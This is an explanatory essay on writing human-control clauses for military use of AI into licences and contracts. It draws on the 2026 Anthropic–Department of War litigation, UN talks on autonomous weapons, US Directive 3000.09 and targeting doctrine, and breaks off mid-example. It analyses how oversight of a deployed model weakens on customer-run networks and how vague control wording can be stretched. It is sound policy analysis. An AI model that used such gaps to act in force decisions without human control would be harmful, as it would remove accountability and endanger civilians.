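# Writing Human Control of Weapons into AI Licences

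## What is a human-control clause, and whom does it bind?

A human-control clause is a term in a licence or contract that forbids or limits uses of an AI model in which no human controls the use of force. How to write one became a practical question in 2026. The US Department of War (the current name of the Department of Defense) wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's language model, for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then cut the company off from federal work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California largely rejected that step in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), while the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

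One reason to put a human-control clause in a contract is that the law of war mostly addresses states. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that it reaches companies only indirectly, for instance through criminal liability for aiding a war crime or through export licences. They also argue, writing mainly about Britain, that legality depends on whether the commander's side performs the delegated task, and uses the results, in line with the rules, rather than on how much of the thinking the commander hands to a machine. If they are right, an any-lawful-use term (a contract term that lets a government use a model for every purpose the law allows) does not by itself guarantee that a human decides anything in particular, so a company that wants that guarantee has to negotiate for it.

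### Policies, contracts and open licences

The company that grants permission to use a model is the licensor, and whoever receives that permission is the licensee. Most licensors publish a usage policy, a list of permitted and forbidden uses that they write alone and apply to all ordinary customers. The policy binds a customer only because the customer's contract incorporates it.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud company, a reseller or another firm's product. Its weapons rule is much broader than a human-control clause because it bars users from developing or operating software for weapons functions, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", even when a human is in charge. An army could do little fighting under that rule, so the policy lets Anthropic agree different restrictions with certain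 government customers if it judges those restrictions, and the safeguards around them, to be adequate.

That exit leads to a negotiated government contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the version of the policy for Department of War work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and had always included the two bans at the centre of the dispute. Human-control clauses belong mainly in such contracts, because nobody needs to ask how much human control is enough while a policy bans all weapons work. The question comes up once a contract allows military work.

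Negotiation also affects who can change the term later. Under its ordinary commercial terms, Anthropic may change the text on 30 days' notice. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* for government agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft give Anthropic less freedom to do so. A new usage policy does not apply to an agency's current order unless the agency buys more services during that order, and if the agency believes the change is material, the two sides agree to negotiate.

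An open-weights licence works differently from both. A model has open weights when anyone can download and run its parameters, the numbers that training produced. The licence accompanies the download, and no negotiation, order form or list of who took a copy is needed. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers several such models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, the terms for most of them are a link to a licence file on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. A licensor could write a human-control clause into a file like that, but the clause would be addressed to people the licensor doesn't know.

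### From the licensor to the military user

Claude's route into the US defence agencies shows how a promise changes as it passes down a supply chain. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, which builds data systems for governments, announced that those agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's AI platform. The platform ran on AWS, in an environment that the Defense Department's information systems agency had accredited. The chain therefore had four parties: the licensor (Anthropic), a cloud provider (AWS), a defence integrator that builds the model into a larger system (Palantir), and the military user. The announcement gave no contract terms, so standard terms have to be used for some of the links.

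Bedrock is a service from the cloud provider AWS through which customers use models from many different companies. Palantir's platform used another AWS service, so the comparison is not exact. On Bedrock, Anthropic itself sells Claude, and a customer who uses the model accepts Anthropic's own terms. The customer therefore promises Anthropic, not AWS, to obey the usage policy. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may look for breaches of a model maker's policy, ask the customer to explain, and suspend access if the customer does not comply or does not reply. AWS reserves these powers without owing Anthropic a duty to use them.

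Under Anthropic's terms on Bedrock, an integrator is the "Customer" and the people it serves are its "Users". Both may use Claude only in line with the policy, but only the customer has agreed to the terms. A contract generally binds only the parties that made it, so the terms make the integrator answerable for its users without making the users answerable to Anthropic.

The usual fix is a flow-down, which requires an intermediary to pass a term on to its own customers and subcontractors. Anthropic (2024) had a mild one in its terms for Vertex, Google's cloud service for AI models, which required the customer to use "reasonable efforts" to make its users comply. An integrator that made reasonable efforts would have met this duty even if a user still did what the policy forbids.

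The record of the 2026 litigation suggests that, on at least some routes to the military, the promise bound only the intermediary. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that the Department's "platform partners" agreed to the usage policy. The memorandum justifying the action against Anthropic, written by Under Secretary Emil Michael, refers to the terms of the company's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". Under such an arrangement, Anthropic can hold the contractor to the policy, but whether anybody can hold the Department to it depends on which of its terms the contractor's own agreement with the Department repeats.

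The Carahsoft version is more direct. The reseller takes the order, but the terms are an agreement between Anthropic and the agency. The agency itself promises to follow the usage policy and to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about its compliance. The analyst or officer using the model has usually not negotiated any terms, and a clause governs that person's conduct only if the agency has turned it into an instruction.

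Some contractors use Claude as a tool, as the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March 2026 noted, and supply the government with products made with it. Such software may contain no model by the time it reaches a military system, so a clause that covers only the military's own "use of the model" would not apply to it.

### What the licensor can see

How much a licensor can check depends on where the model runs. In a hosted deployment, the model runs on servers where the licensor operates its own safeguards, so the licensor can see at least some of the requests and answers, but not what people do with the answers. In a customer-run deployment, the model runs on a network that the licensor cannot see into or alter, so the licensor knows only what the customer chooses to report. With open weights, the licensor sees nothing once somebody has downloaded the model.

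OpenAI presents its deal with the Department as the hosted kind. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* argues that the deal's limits are more enforceable than those in Anthropic's original contract, because the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI's safety systems stay in place and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI is describing its own contract, so it is not a neutral judge. Neither is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo.

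Claude ran on the Department's systems as a customer-run deployment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running there, or read the Department's prompts. A safeguard gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the safeguard could not intervene. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

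Training is one control that does stay with the model wherever it runs. A model can refuse a task even on a sealed network, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit gave weight to the fact that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. But on a sealed network, Anthropic, as licensor, would not learn that someone had tried to break the clause, or that a later attempt had worked.

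Cloud services can also fall between the hosted and the customer-run form. For the newest Claude models on Bedrock, AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have people review them, and that Anthropic, the licensor, does not receive them. This does not show that a classified network works the same way.

### Four conditions for an enforceable term

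A human-control clause can be valid in law and still be useless to the party that asked for it. To be enforceable in practice, it has to meet four conditions. It must be determinate, meaning that both sides can tell what breaks it. It must be observable, meaning that a breach leaves evidence. It must be attributable, meaning that the evidence points to a party the clause binds. And it must have a remedy, meaning a consequence that the licensor can actually bring about.

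The simplest human-control clause would be a promise by the licensee to "keep meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase comes from debates at the United Nations, where it means more than nominal control, but its content is in dispute.

The promise is clear in extreme cases. Anthropic has described a deployment in which Claude independently identifies an object as a military target, determines that the criteria for attack are met and launches the strike. Anyone would call that a breach. But suppose a model goes through drone footage and proposes forty vehicles for attack, and an officer approves the whole list in two minutes. The licensor may call this a breach, since three seconds per vehicle is not a review. The military may reply that a trained officer chose the search area and was free to strike out any vehicle on the list. Both are reading the promise honestly, and its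 wording does not settle which of them is right. Sari and Evans give a similar case, in which a commander relies on a system's output to decide whether an attack is likely to harm civilians. They call the line between supporting and replacing human judgment "at best fluid".

More specific wording than this has already caused trouble. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered an ongoing military operation overseas, which left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave a milder account, in which an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, the record did not show what the concern was, and Amodei had told the Department that the company did not object to the use. Even on that account, the Department and its supplier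 had to talk to establish that the use was allowed.

People give an open standard its meaning by applying it to known facts, but a licensor outside a customer-run network has no facts to apply it to. This weakens an otherwise fair defence of the bare promise, which is that law is full of vague standards and manages well enough with them. Sari and Evans make that point about the law of armed conflict, which requires armies to give "effective" advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, circumstances permitting. The drafters left this open on purpose, because no text could list every situation in advance.

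Anthropic also cannot observe whether the promise is kept. Hosting the model would be of limited help, because human control happens largely outside the model. A log of prompts and outputs may show that Claude proposed forty vehicles as targets, but not whether the officer then studied them or just clicked through. The bare promise doesn't oblige anyone to record that. The duty to cooperate with requests for information gives Anthropic a right to ask, which has some value, but Anthropic first needs a reason to ask, and the record may not exist.

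Anthropic's rule for civilian uses does better. When Claude's output informs a decision such as a medical treatment or a loan, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it before anyone relies on it. The policy defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. This person must also have the authority to change the recommendation. For machinery that could injure people, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. "Meaningfully" is still the vaguest word in the rule, but an outsider could check facts such as who reviewed the output and whether the review came before the decision.

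Attribution fails because the bare promise does not specify whose control counts. Suppose the integrator designed a screen that approves a whole list with one click, a commander set the two-minute limit, and the agency's lawyers had never heard of the clause. If only the integrator made the promise to Anthropic, evidence of the commander's time limit implicates someone who has no obligation to Anthropic. The integrator can truthfully say that its software allowed a longer review.

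The bare promise contains no remedy, so any remedy has to come from the rest of the contract. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock let it suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the usage policy. The Carahsoft version allows Anthropic to suspend or end the service for a breach only as far as the applicable law permits, and it requires Anthropic to keep performing while a claim under the terms is pending. Even a full right to suspend would change little on a customer-run network, because Anthropic cannot switch off a model that is already there, though it could still withhold the next model.

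## How do UN negotiators and armed forces define human control?

A company that finds "meaningful human control" too vague for a contract can look for better wording in the United Nations discussions on autonomous weapons, which governments have held since 2014, and in the US military's written policy on them, which dates from 2012. Both have produced workable definitions of an autonomous weapon system, roughly a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. How much control a human must keep over such a weapon is far less settled, and some of the vagueness is deliberate.

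### Where the phrase came from

The British campaign group Article 36, named after a treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". From 2013 the group argued that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Several governments that had shown little interest in a ban were willing to discuss this. The idea could be understood without a technical background, and governments could discuss it without first agreeing on what makes a machine autonomous. The phrase's ambiguity also helped, because governments that disagreed about particular weapons could all support it.

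Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for a UN meeting in April 2016, tried to work out what the control consists of. They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. And someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, has no control in any substantive sense. From there they arrive at four elements:

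- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that an operator can find out what goals and reasoning lie behind its actions.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the context in which it will operate.
- A human acts while that information is still current, and somebody or something can intervene in time.
- Particular people are accountable for the result, to a certain standard.

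A licensor would struggle to apply this list. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology, and the intervention may come from another system rather than a person. Roff and Moyes concede that it may be hard to specify how much of each element is enough. For them, "meaningful" mainly signals that policymakers still have to define the required control, and where they draw the line will be a political choice.

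The two are much firmer about what the human must control. A commander close to the fighting has to apply legal judgment to each attack, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to another unless a human orders it to. A general's approval of the whole campaign is not enough. They worry that armies will stretch the word "attack" to cover everything a weapon hits over a wide area and a long period, so that the commander who approves it knows very little about any of the places involved. But they also acknowledge that the law sets no practical limits on an attack. One attack can include several strikes on several objects, and nobody has settled how close together in space or time these must be. A contract that required human control over "each attack" would have the same problem unless it defined the word.

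Legal scholars have since approached the matter by asking what the human is there to do. One answer gives the human three jobs. The human has to stop mistakes that a trained soldier would notice and a machine would not, to remain someone whom a court could hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions about people's lives. How much control this requires varies with the weapon and the setting. The proposal uses five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

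1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and engages, while a human supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and engages on the basis of its mission goals, with no further human involvement.

Under this proposal, the first two levels are the default, and states must agree to an exception for anything looser. A system that only shoots down incoming missiles might operate at the fourth level. Weapons that circle an area looking for targets, learn during use or operate in swarms should stay near the strict end of the scale because their behaviour is harder to predict. The fifth level is prohibited unless the limits on time and space are so tight that the choice of target can still be traced to a person.

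This scheme is more useful to a drafter than a single phrase, because a contract can assign a level of control to a particular use. But it relies on an international list of exceptions, which does not exist.

### The UN talks and their definition

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. It has 128 member states, according to the legal news service Jurist. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal, and a text tends to survive only if governments that disagree can each interpret it in a way they accept.

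A Group of Governmental Experts does the drafting. In 2023 the member states told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). With the last four words, the states avoided an argument about whether the result would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put forward a draft called the rolling text, which the group revised until it adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

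Paragraph 25 of that report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, examines the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

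Much depends on what "selecting" a target means. Suppose an officer orders a weapon to hunt for tanks, and it finds and destroys one. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that there is no authoritative account of whether the target was selected when the officer chose the category or when the weapon picked out that particular tank. If choosing the category is enough, an army could argue that a human selected every tank in the area before the weapon took off.

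The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provides that a weapon can still be autonomous when a human operator sets the target's parameters. On the last day of the talks, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Chair read a further understanding into the record. He distinguished a specific group of targets that military personnel have determined, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack. A weapon that determines its targets within a class still meets the definition of an autonomous weapon.

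He also stressed the words "is capable of". The group had considered definitions based on what a system was designed for, or on its primary function, but did not adopt them. Sari points out that this test, combined with the loose phrase "operating together", could cover a great deal of equipment. In a modern network, one sensor may detect an object, a program elsewhere may analyse the data, and a weapon may use the output. On a literal reading, each part could count as a component of an autonomous weapon because it is capable of contributing. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components. That would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The Chair maintained that "operating together" has the same meaning, which Sari doubts.

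This is awkward for companies that license general-purpose AI, because a language model that runs on a distant server and was not built for weapons might become part of an autonomous weapon system if someone connects its output to one.

### The control requirement

The requirement for human control weakened during drafting. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that a November 2024 version prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The December 2025 version replaced this prohibition with a statement that such judgement and control are "needed" to ensure that use of the weapons complies with international law, and listed measures that states "should" take to provide them.

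Several of the measures are fairly concrete. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. There should be a way to deactivate it in time, or a mechanism for it to destroy or disable itself. A human should assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command, but none of the measures requires a human to approve a particular strike.

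US and Russian diplomats had several more safeguards deleted on the last day of bargaining, according to Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua report on a *Washington Post* investigation. These safeguards would have required systems to operate predictably and reliably, users to consider ethical factors, and humans to review AI-identified military targets before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The *Post* relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Austria's public account is compatible with theirs. In the transcript of a September preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and partly fundamental changes that "a few delegations" had introduced at the last minute.

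The language on predictability had already disappeared once. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the draft no longer required effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible. The July draft restored a similar requirement, which the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but the requirement met opposition again in September.

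The word order also differs. The December draft has "human judgement and control", whereas in September both the Chair and Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment". In the second phrase, "human" may describe only the judgment, so a government could argue that software is allowed to do the controlling. This may read too much into a spoken phrase, but lawyers do argue over such wording.

Before the report was adopted, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that its references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. In Türkiye's view, a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. Both Türkiye, which regards advance authorisation as enough, and Austria, which argues that humans must always remain in control, support the report.

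### The November conference and the four positions

Before the member states met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed that they open negotiations and complete a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). They did not agree to that. On 21 November they gave the expert group a mandate to elaborate an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". A company drafting a licence now has no agreed international standard to refer to, and the eventual standard may be voluntary.

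The United States favoured voluntary norms at the conference. Russia holds that the existing law of armed conflict already applies in full, and its delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

Existing weapons are a good argument for leaving the standard open. The Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun that defends ships, has been in service since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. It detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without any operator input during the engagement, and hardly anyone thinks a sailor should have to approve each burst. A treaty that required a fixed amount of human control would need an exception for the Phalanx, and then more exceptions for later weapons.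 Commanders already have a duty to protect civilians, whichever weapon they use. Russia adds that autonomous weapons might reduce the harm war does to civilians.

Most governments reply that the drafters of existing law did not have automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Austria's argument about legal clarity is probably the strongest. If every state decides for itself what control means, the law of armed conflict will end up with many national versions, and armies will disagree about whether the same strike is lawful. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the September report weaker than the progress in the talks,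 but still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The Red Cross wants two limits on autonomous weapons. The first is a ban on those that people trigger by being present or close, or whose target profile represents a person. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers, at serious risk of unlawful attack. The second would let all other autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. These objects stay military, whereas a civilian bus that carries troops for an afternoon is a lawful target only while it does so. An autonomous weapon might strike the bus after it has gone back to carrying passengers. Earlier drafts included the second limit, but the July draft dropped it.

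### The US directive

The US military follows the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, annotated the changes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023).

The directive uses three categories. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon that a person can watch and stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A forty-year-old gun can therefore be autonomous, and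 a missile with modern electronics is semi-autonomous if a pilot picked its target.

The directive classifies a weapon by its "intended" use, while paragraph 25 of the UN text goes by what the weapon can do. A weapon that could find and attack targets by itself, but that the military intends to use only against targets an operator has chosen, therefore appears to be semi-autonomous under the directive. The directive narrows this difference somewhat, because a weapon with a mode in which it is meant to function autonomously cannot avoid review by being classed as semi-autonomous.

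The central rule is that weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human to approve each attack, and it sets no minimum level of judgment. A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, by deciding where, when and against what to send the weapon. American diplomats have relied on the phrase in the UN talks for years. Scharre thought that any change to it in 2023 would have been very significant, but the wording stayed the same.

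The rest of the directive is more exact. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match the commander's intentions. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Scharre reads this as preventing the Department from fielding autonomous weapons with no limits in time and space. The 2023 revision added the area limit but softened the general requirement, which used to be that testing would "ensure" that weapons function properly.

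New autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the research under secretary for the first approval and the acquisition under secretary for the second. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the operating environment of an approved weapon can require a new review.

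Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as the targets are equipment and not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment.
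- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Scharre noticed that the third exemption lacks the second's condition about sudden or overwhelming attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Acquisition rules are supposed to require officials to document why an exempt weapon needs no senior review, so there should be some paperwork for most systems.

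The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems. A licensed general-purpose model that summarises intelligence or ranks possible targets for an analyst would normally be outside it.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September, as Tan reported. Several provisions of the 2023 text resemble those that American diplomats helped remove from the UN report.

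### British, NATO and Chinese definitions

British military doctrine on unmanned aircraft used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding a commander's higher-level intent, and called everything simpler "automated". Almost no weapon in existence would have qualified as autonomous, and a House of Lords committee criticised the definition as out of step with other countries. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI instead requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Setting a system's operating limits in advance can be enough to meet this requirement.

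NATO's glossary defines an autonomous system as one that uses its knowledge and a developing awareness of the situation to decide and act towards a goal within defined parameters, possibly in unpredictable ways. The definition is not specific to weapons and sets no standard for human control.

China set out the narrowest definition of a lethal autonomous weapon in a 2018 position paper for the expert group. The paper listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, it works without human intervention during the entire task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that go beyond human expectations. China could support a ban on such weapons without giving up much, because an army has no reason to want a weapon it cannot stop.

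### One radar-hunting drone under each definition

Suppose an army launches one or more drones with warheads to circle over an area of 30 by 30 kilometres for up to six hours. Each drone searches for radar signals that match a stored list and dives into a radar it finds. An officer chose the area, the time and the list, but nobody looks at the particular radar before a drone strikes it. Such weapons are called loitering munitions. One existing model, Israel's Harpy NG, can search for radars for up to nine hours without human intervention after launch.

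| Definition or standard | Result for the drone | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control over each attack (Roff and Moyes) | Doubtful | A human must judge each attack, but the army may argue that all strikes in the area form one attack |
| Five-level scale | Not acceptable | It works at the fifth level, and the area and time are wide |
| UN expert group, paragraph 25 | Autonomous weapon | It chooses within a class of targets, and its warhead can kill |
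| Control measures of December 2025 (GGE on LAWS) | Can comply | The officer limited target type, area and time; a limit on strikes and a means of deactivation are also needed |
| Red Cross proposals (ICRC) | Passes both proposed limits | A military radar is military by nature, and its profile does not represent a person |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapon, allowed after senior review | No operator selects the individual radar, and no exemption fits an offensive search |
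| Older British doctrine | Not autonomous | It matches signals to a list and has no grasp of the commander's intent |
| British policy of 2022 | Can comply | Advance limits can count as human involvement |
| NATO glossary | Unclear | It acts towards a goal within limits, but has little awareness of the situation |
| China's paper of 2018 | Not a lethal autonomous weapon | It attacks only radars and does not learn, and the operator may be able to recall it |

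The two texts that matter most to an American contract both class the drone as an autonomous weapon, but neither rules out its use. The army could still send it under a clause that only required compliance with Directive 3000.09, but not under one that banned autonomous weapons as the directive defines them.

If the officer instead orders the drone to destroy the four radars of one battery that scouts located that morning, a human has selected a specific group of targets. Under the directive, a drone built only for such missions would then count as semi-autonomous. The UN Chair's understanding also distinguishes a specific group of targets from a class of targets. But if the same drone could hunt for any radar after a change of settings, the capability test makes the UN answer less certain.

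Adding a video link and an abort button makes the drone operator-supervised, which the directive still counts as autonomous. It still needs senior review because it searches for targets rather than defending something. On the five-level scale it moves up to the fourth level, which is acceptable only for defensive systems. Making the drone wait for a person to approve each radar has a larger effect.

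The facts can also change in six hours. A crew may drive a mobile radar next to a school after the drone has taken off. The law requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. According to Sari, the Red Cross suggests that the operator must complete this verification before launch. Sari himself argues that this is impossible, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack, and before launch the operator knows only its category. If he is right, the officer's judgment at launch is necessary but does not fulfil the whole duty, and someone has to decide whether a machine may do the rest.

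### Which wording a contract could borrow

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is the best starting point. The US military already uses it, and the Red Cross definition is very similar, so neither side of a contract could call it unusual. It also depends on a question of fact, which is whether an operator had to do anything between activation and the strike. The directive's phrase "individual targets or specific target groups" describes what an operator must select for a weapon to fall outside the definition. A drafter should add the UN Chair's distinction between a class of targets and a specific group, because otherwise an army can claim that an operator "selected" every radar in a region.

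The December draft's limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements are also useful, because an officer can write them down before a launch and someone can compare them with events afterwards. The draft gives no figures, so the parties would have to agree on them or require the commander to set them for each mission. A licence could use Red Cross wording to exclude weapons that target people, if the licensor wants that restriction and the government accepts it.

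The capability test suits a licence less well. Diplomats have reason to use it because they want to know what a weapon could do before anyone builds or sells it. A licence governs what a customer does with a model, and a general-purpose model can contribute to almost anything. A clause that prohibited connecting Claude to any system "capable of" autonomous attack might stop a navy from using Claude for maintenance records on a ship that carries a Phalanx. The older phrase "functionally integrated" would at least limit the clause to models the weapon needs to work.

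The operative part of a clause should not use "meaningful", "context-appropriate" or "appropriate levels" without a definition. Governments chose or kept these words because each could keep interpreting them in its own way. That ambiguity was reasonable when the aim was to get Russia, Türkiye and Austria to accept one document. Two parties to a contract don't need the agreement of 128 states, and they will have to argue later about what the word means.

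Precise wording about weapons would still miss much of what armed forces do with language models, because all of these definitions are about machines that select and engage targets. If a model proposes forty vehicles as targets and an officer approves them, the missile fired at them is semi-autonomous under the directive, however little the officer looked at the list.

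## When does a model's help with targeting become a decision to attack?

By the time an officer approves a model's list of forty vehicles, people or software have already found and identified the vehicles and proposed attacking them, and may also have ranked them and chosen a missile for each. A language model can help with all of this, so a human-control clause has to specify which steps a human must do. The military's own account of the targeting process is a good place to start.

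### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the next century it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything that moves on the Earth's surface. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts, this became an unofficial slogan, which later grew to include "engage" and "assess". The six words are now the official steps for dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for the day's plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes them:

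1. Find: sensors detect something that may be worth attacking, and staff put it forward for further investigation.
2. Fix: staff establish what it is and where it is, precisely enough to strike it.
3. Track: sensors keep following it. If they lose it, staff go back to the fix step or even the find step.
4. Target: staff check the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval to attack.
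5. Engage: staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator.
6. Assess: staff find out what the attack achieved and may recommend another.

Approval comes in the target step and the order to attack comes in the engage step, so different people may be responsible for each. The steps can also merge. For example, if an armed drone detects a target itself, its crew may be able to attack without a lengthy approval process.

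When there is more time, staff use deliberate targeting. They put the target into an air tasking order, the daily plan that assigns missions to aircraft, and usually have about five such orders in different stages of preparation or review. Once the joint force commander approves the missions, the crews receive the authority to carry them out. A crew may attack a target that other people identified and approved well before take-off. In a reservation to NATO's (2016) targeting doctrine, Italy stated that positive identification must always happen during the mission in dynamic targeting, but not necessarily in deliberate targeting.

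The doctrine dates from November 2021, and the U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) still lists it as current. The doctrine defines a target as something "considered for possible engagement", so an object can be on a target list before anyone has decided to attack it. A clause that forbids a model to "select targets" could therefore forbid target nomination, which is proposing a particular person, object or place for attack, or only target selection, which is deciding to attack a particular target.

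### Six grades of help

A model's possible roles fall into six grades, depending on what happens to its output. The same model can work at several grades in one afternoon.

| Grade | What the model puts out | What a human still decides | Event that marks the next grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background analysis | Summaries, forecasts and answers that single out no particular object | Where to look, and for what | An output identifies and locates a particular object |
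| Detection and classification | A position and a label, such as "rocket launcher" | Whether the label is right and whether the object matters | The output puts the object on a list of proposed targets |
| Target nomination | A proposal to attack that object | Whether the proposal is sound, how urgent it is and which weapon would suit it | The output gives the proposal a rank or a weapon |
| Ranking and weapon matching | An order of priority, with a weapon for each target | Which targets to attack | An entry changes from "proposed" to "approved" without a person's decision on it |
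| Target selection | The decision to attack a particular target | Whether to release the weapon | A command to fire goes out without a person's order |
| Engagement | The command that releases the weapon | Only the limits set beforehand, and whether to abort if there is still time | None, as the attack is under way |

*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) divides targeting differently, separating intelligence processing from target nomination, and both from "last mile targeting", in which a weapon finishes an attack after losing contact with its operator. Many researchers use "decision support" for everything that informs the human's choice, including nominations. In a contract, the term should exclude nomination, because a summary of the enemy's habits and a proposal to kill someone need different rules.

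A hypothetical strike cell consists of an analyst, a weapons specialist, a lawyer and a commander. Enemy rocket launchers are firing from somewhere in a valley. The analyst asks a model how this enemy unit usually behaves. The model's answer, based on a year of reports, is that the unit hides its launchers in orchards by day and moves them alongside fuel trucks. The commander sends a drone to look at the orchards. The cell does not yet have a list of targets.

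The drone films 200 vehicles, and the model labels 41 of them as rocket launchers. The analyst sees that one is a crane truck and corrects the label. The cell now has a list of 40 launchers, but it is only an inventory, like a list of bridges.

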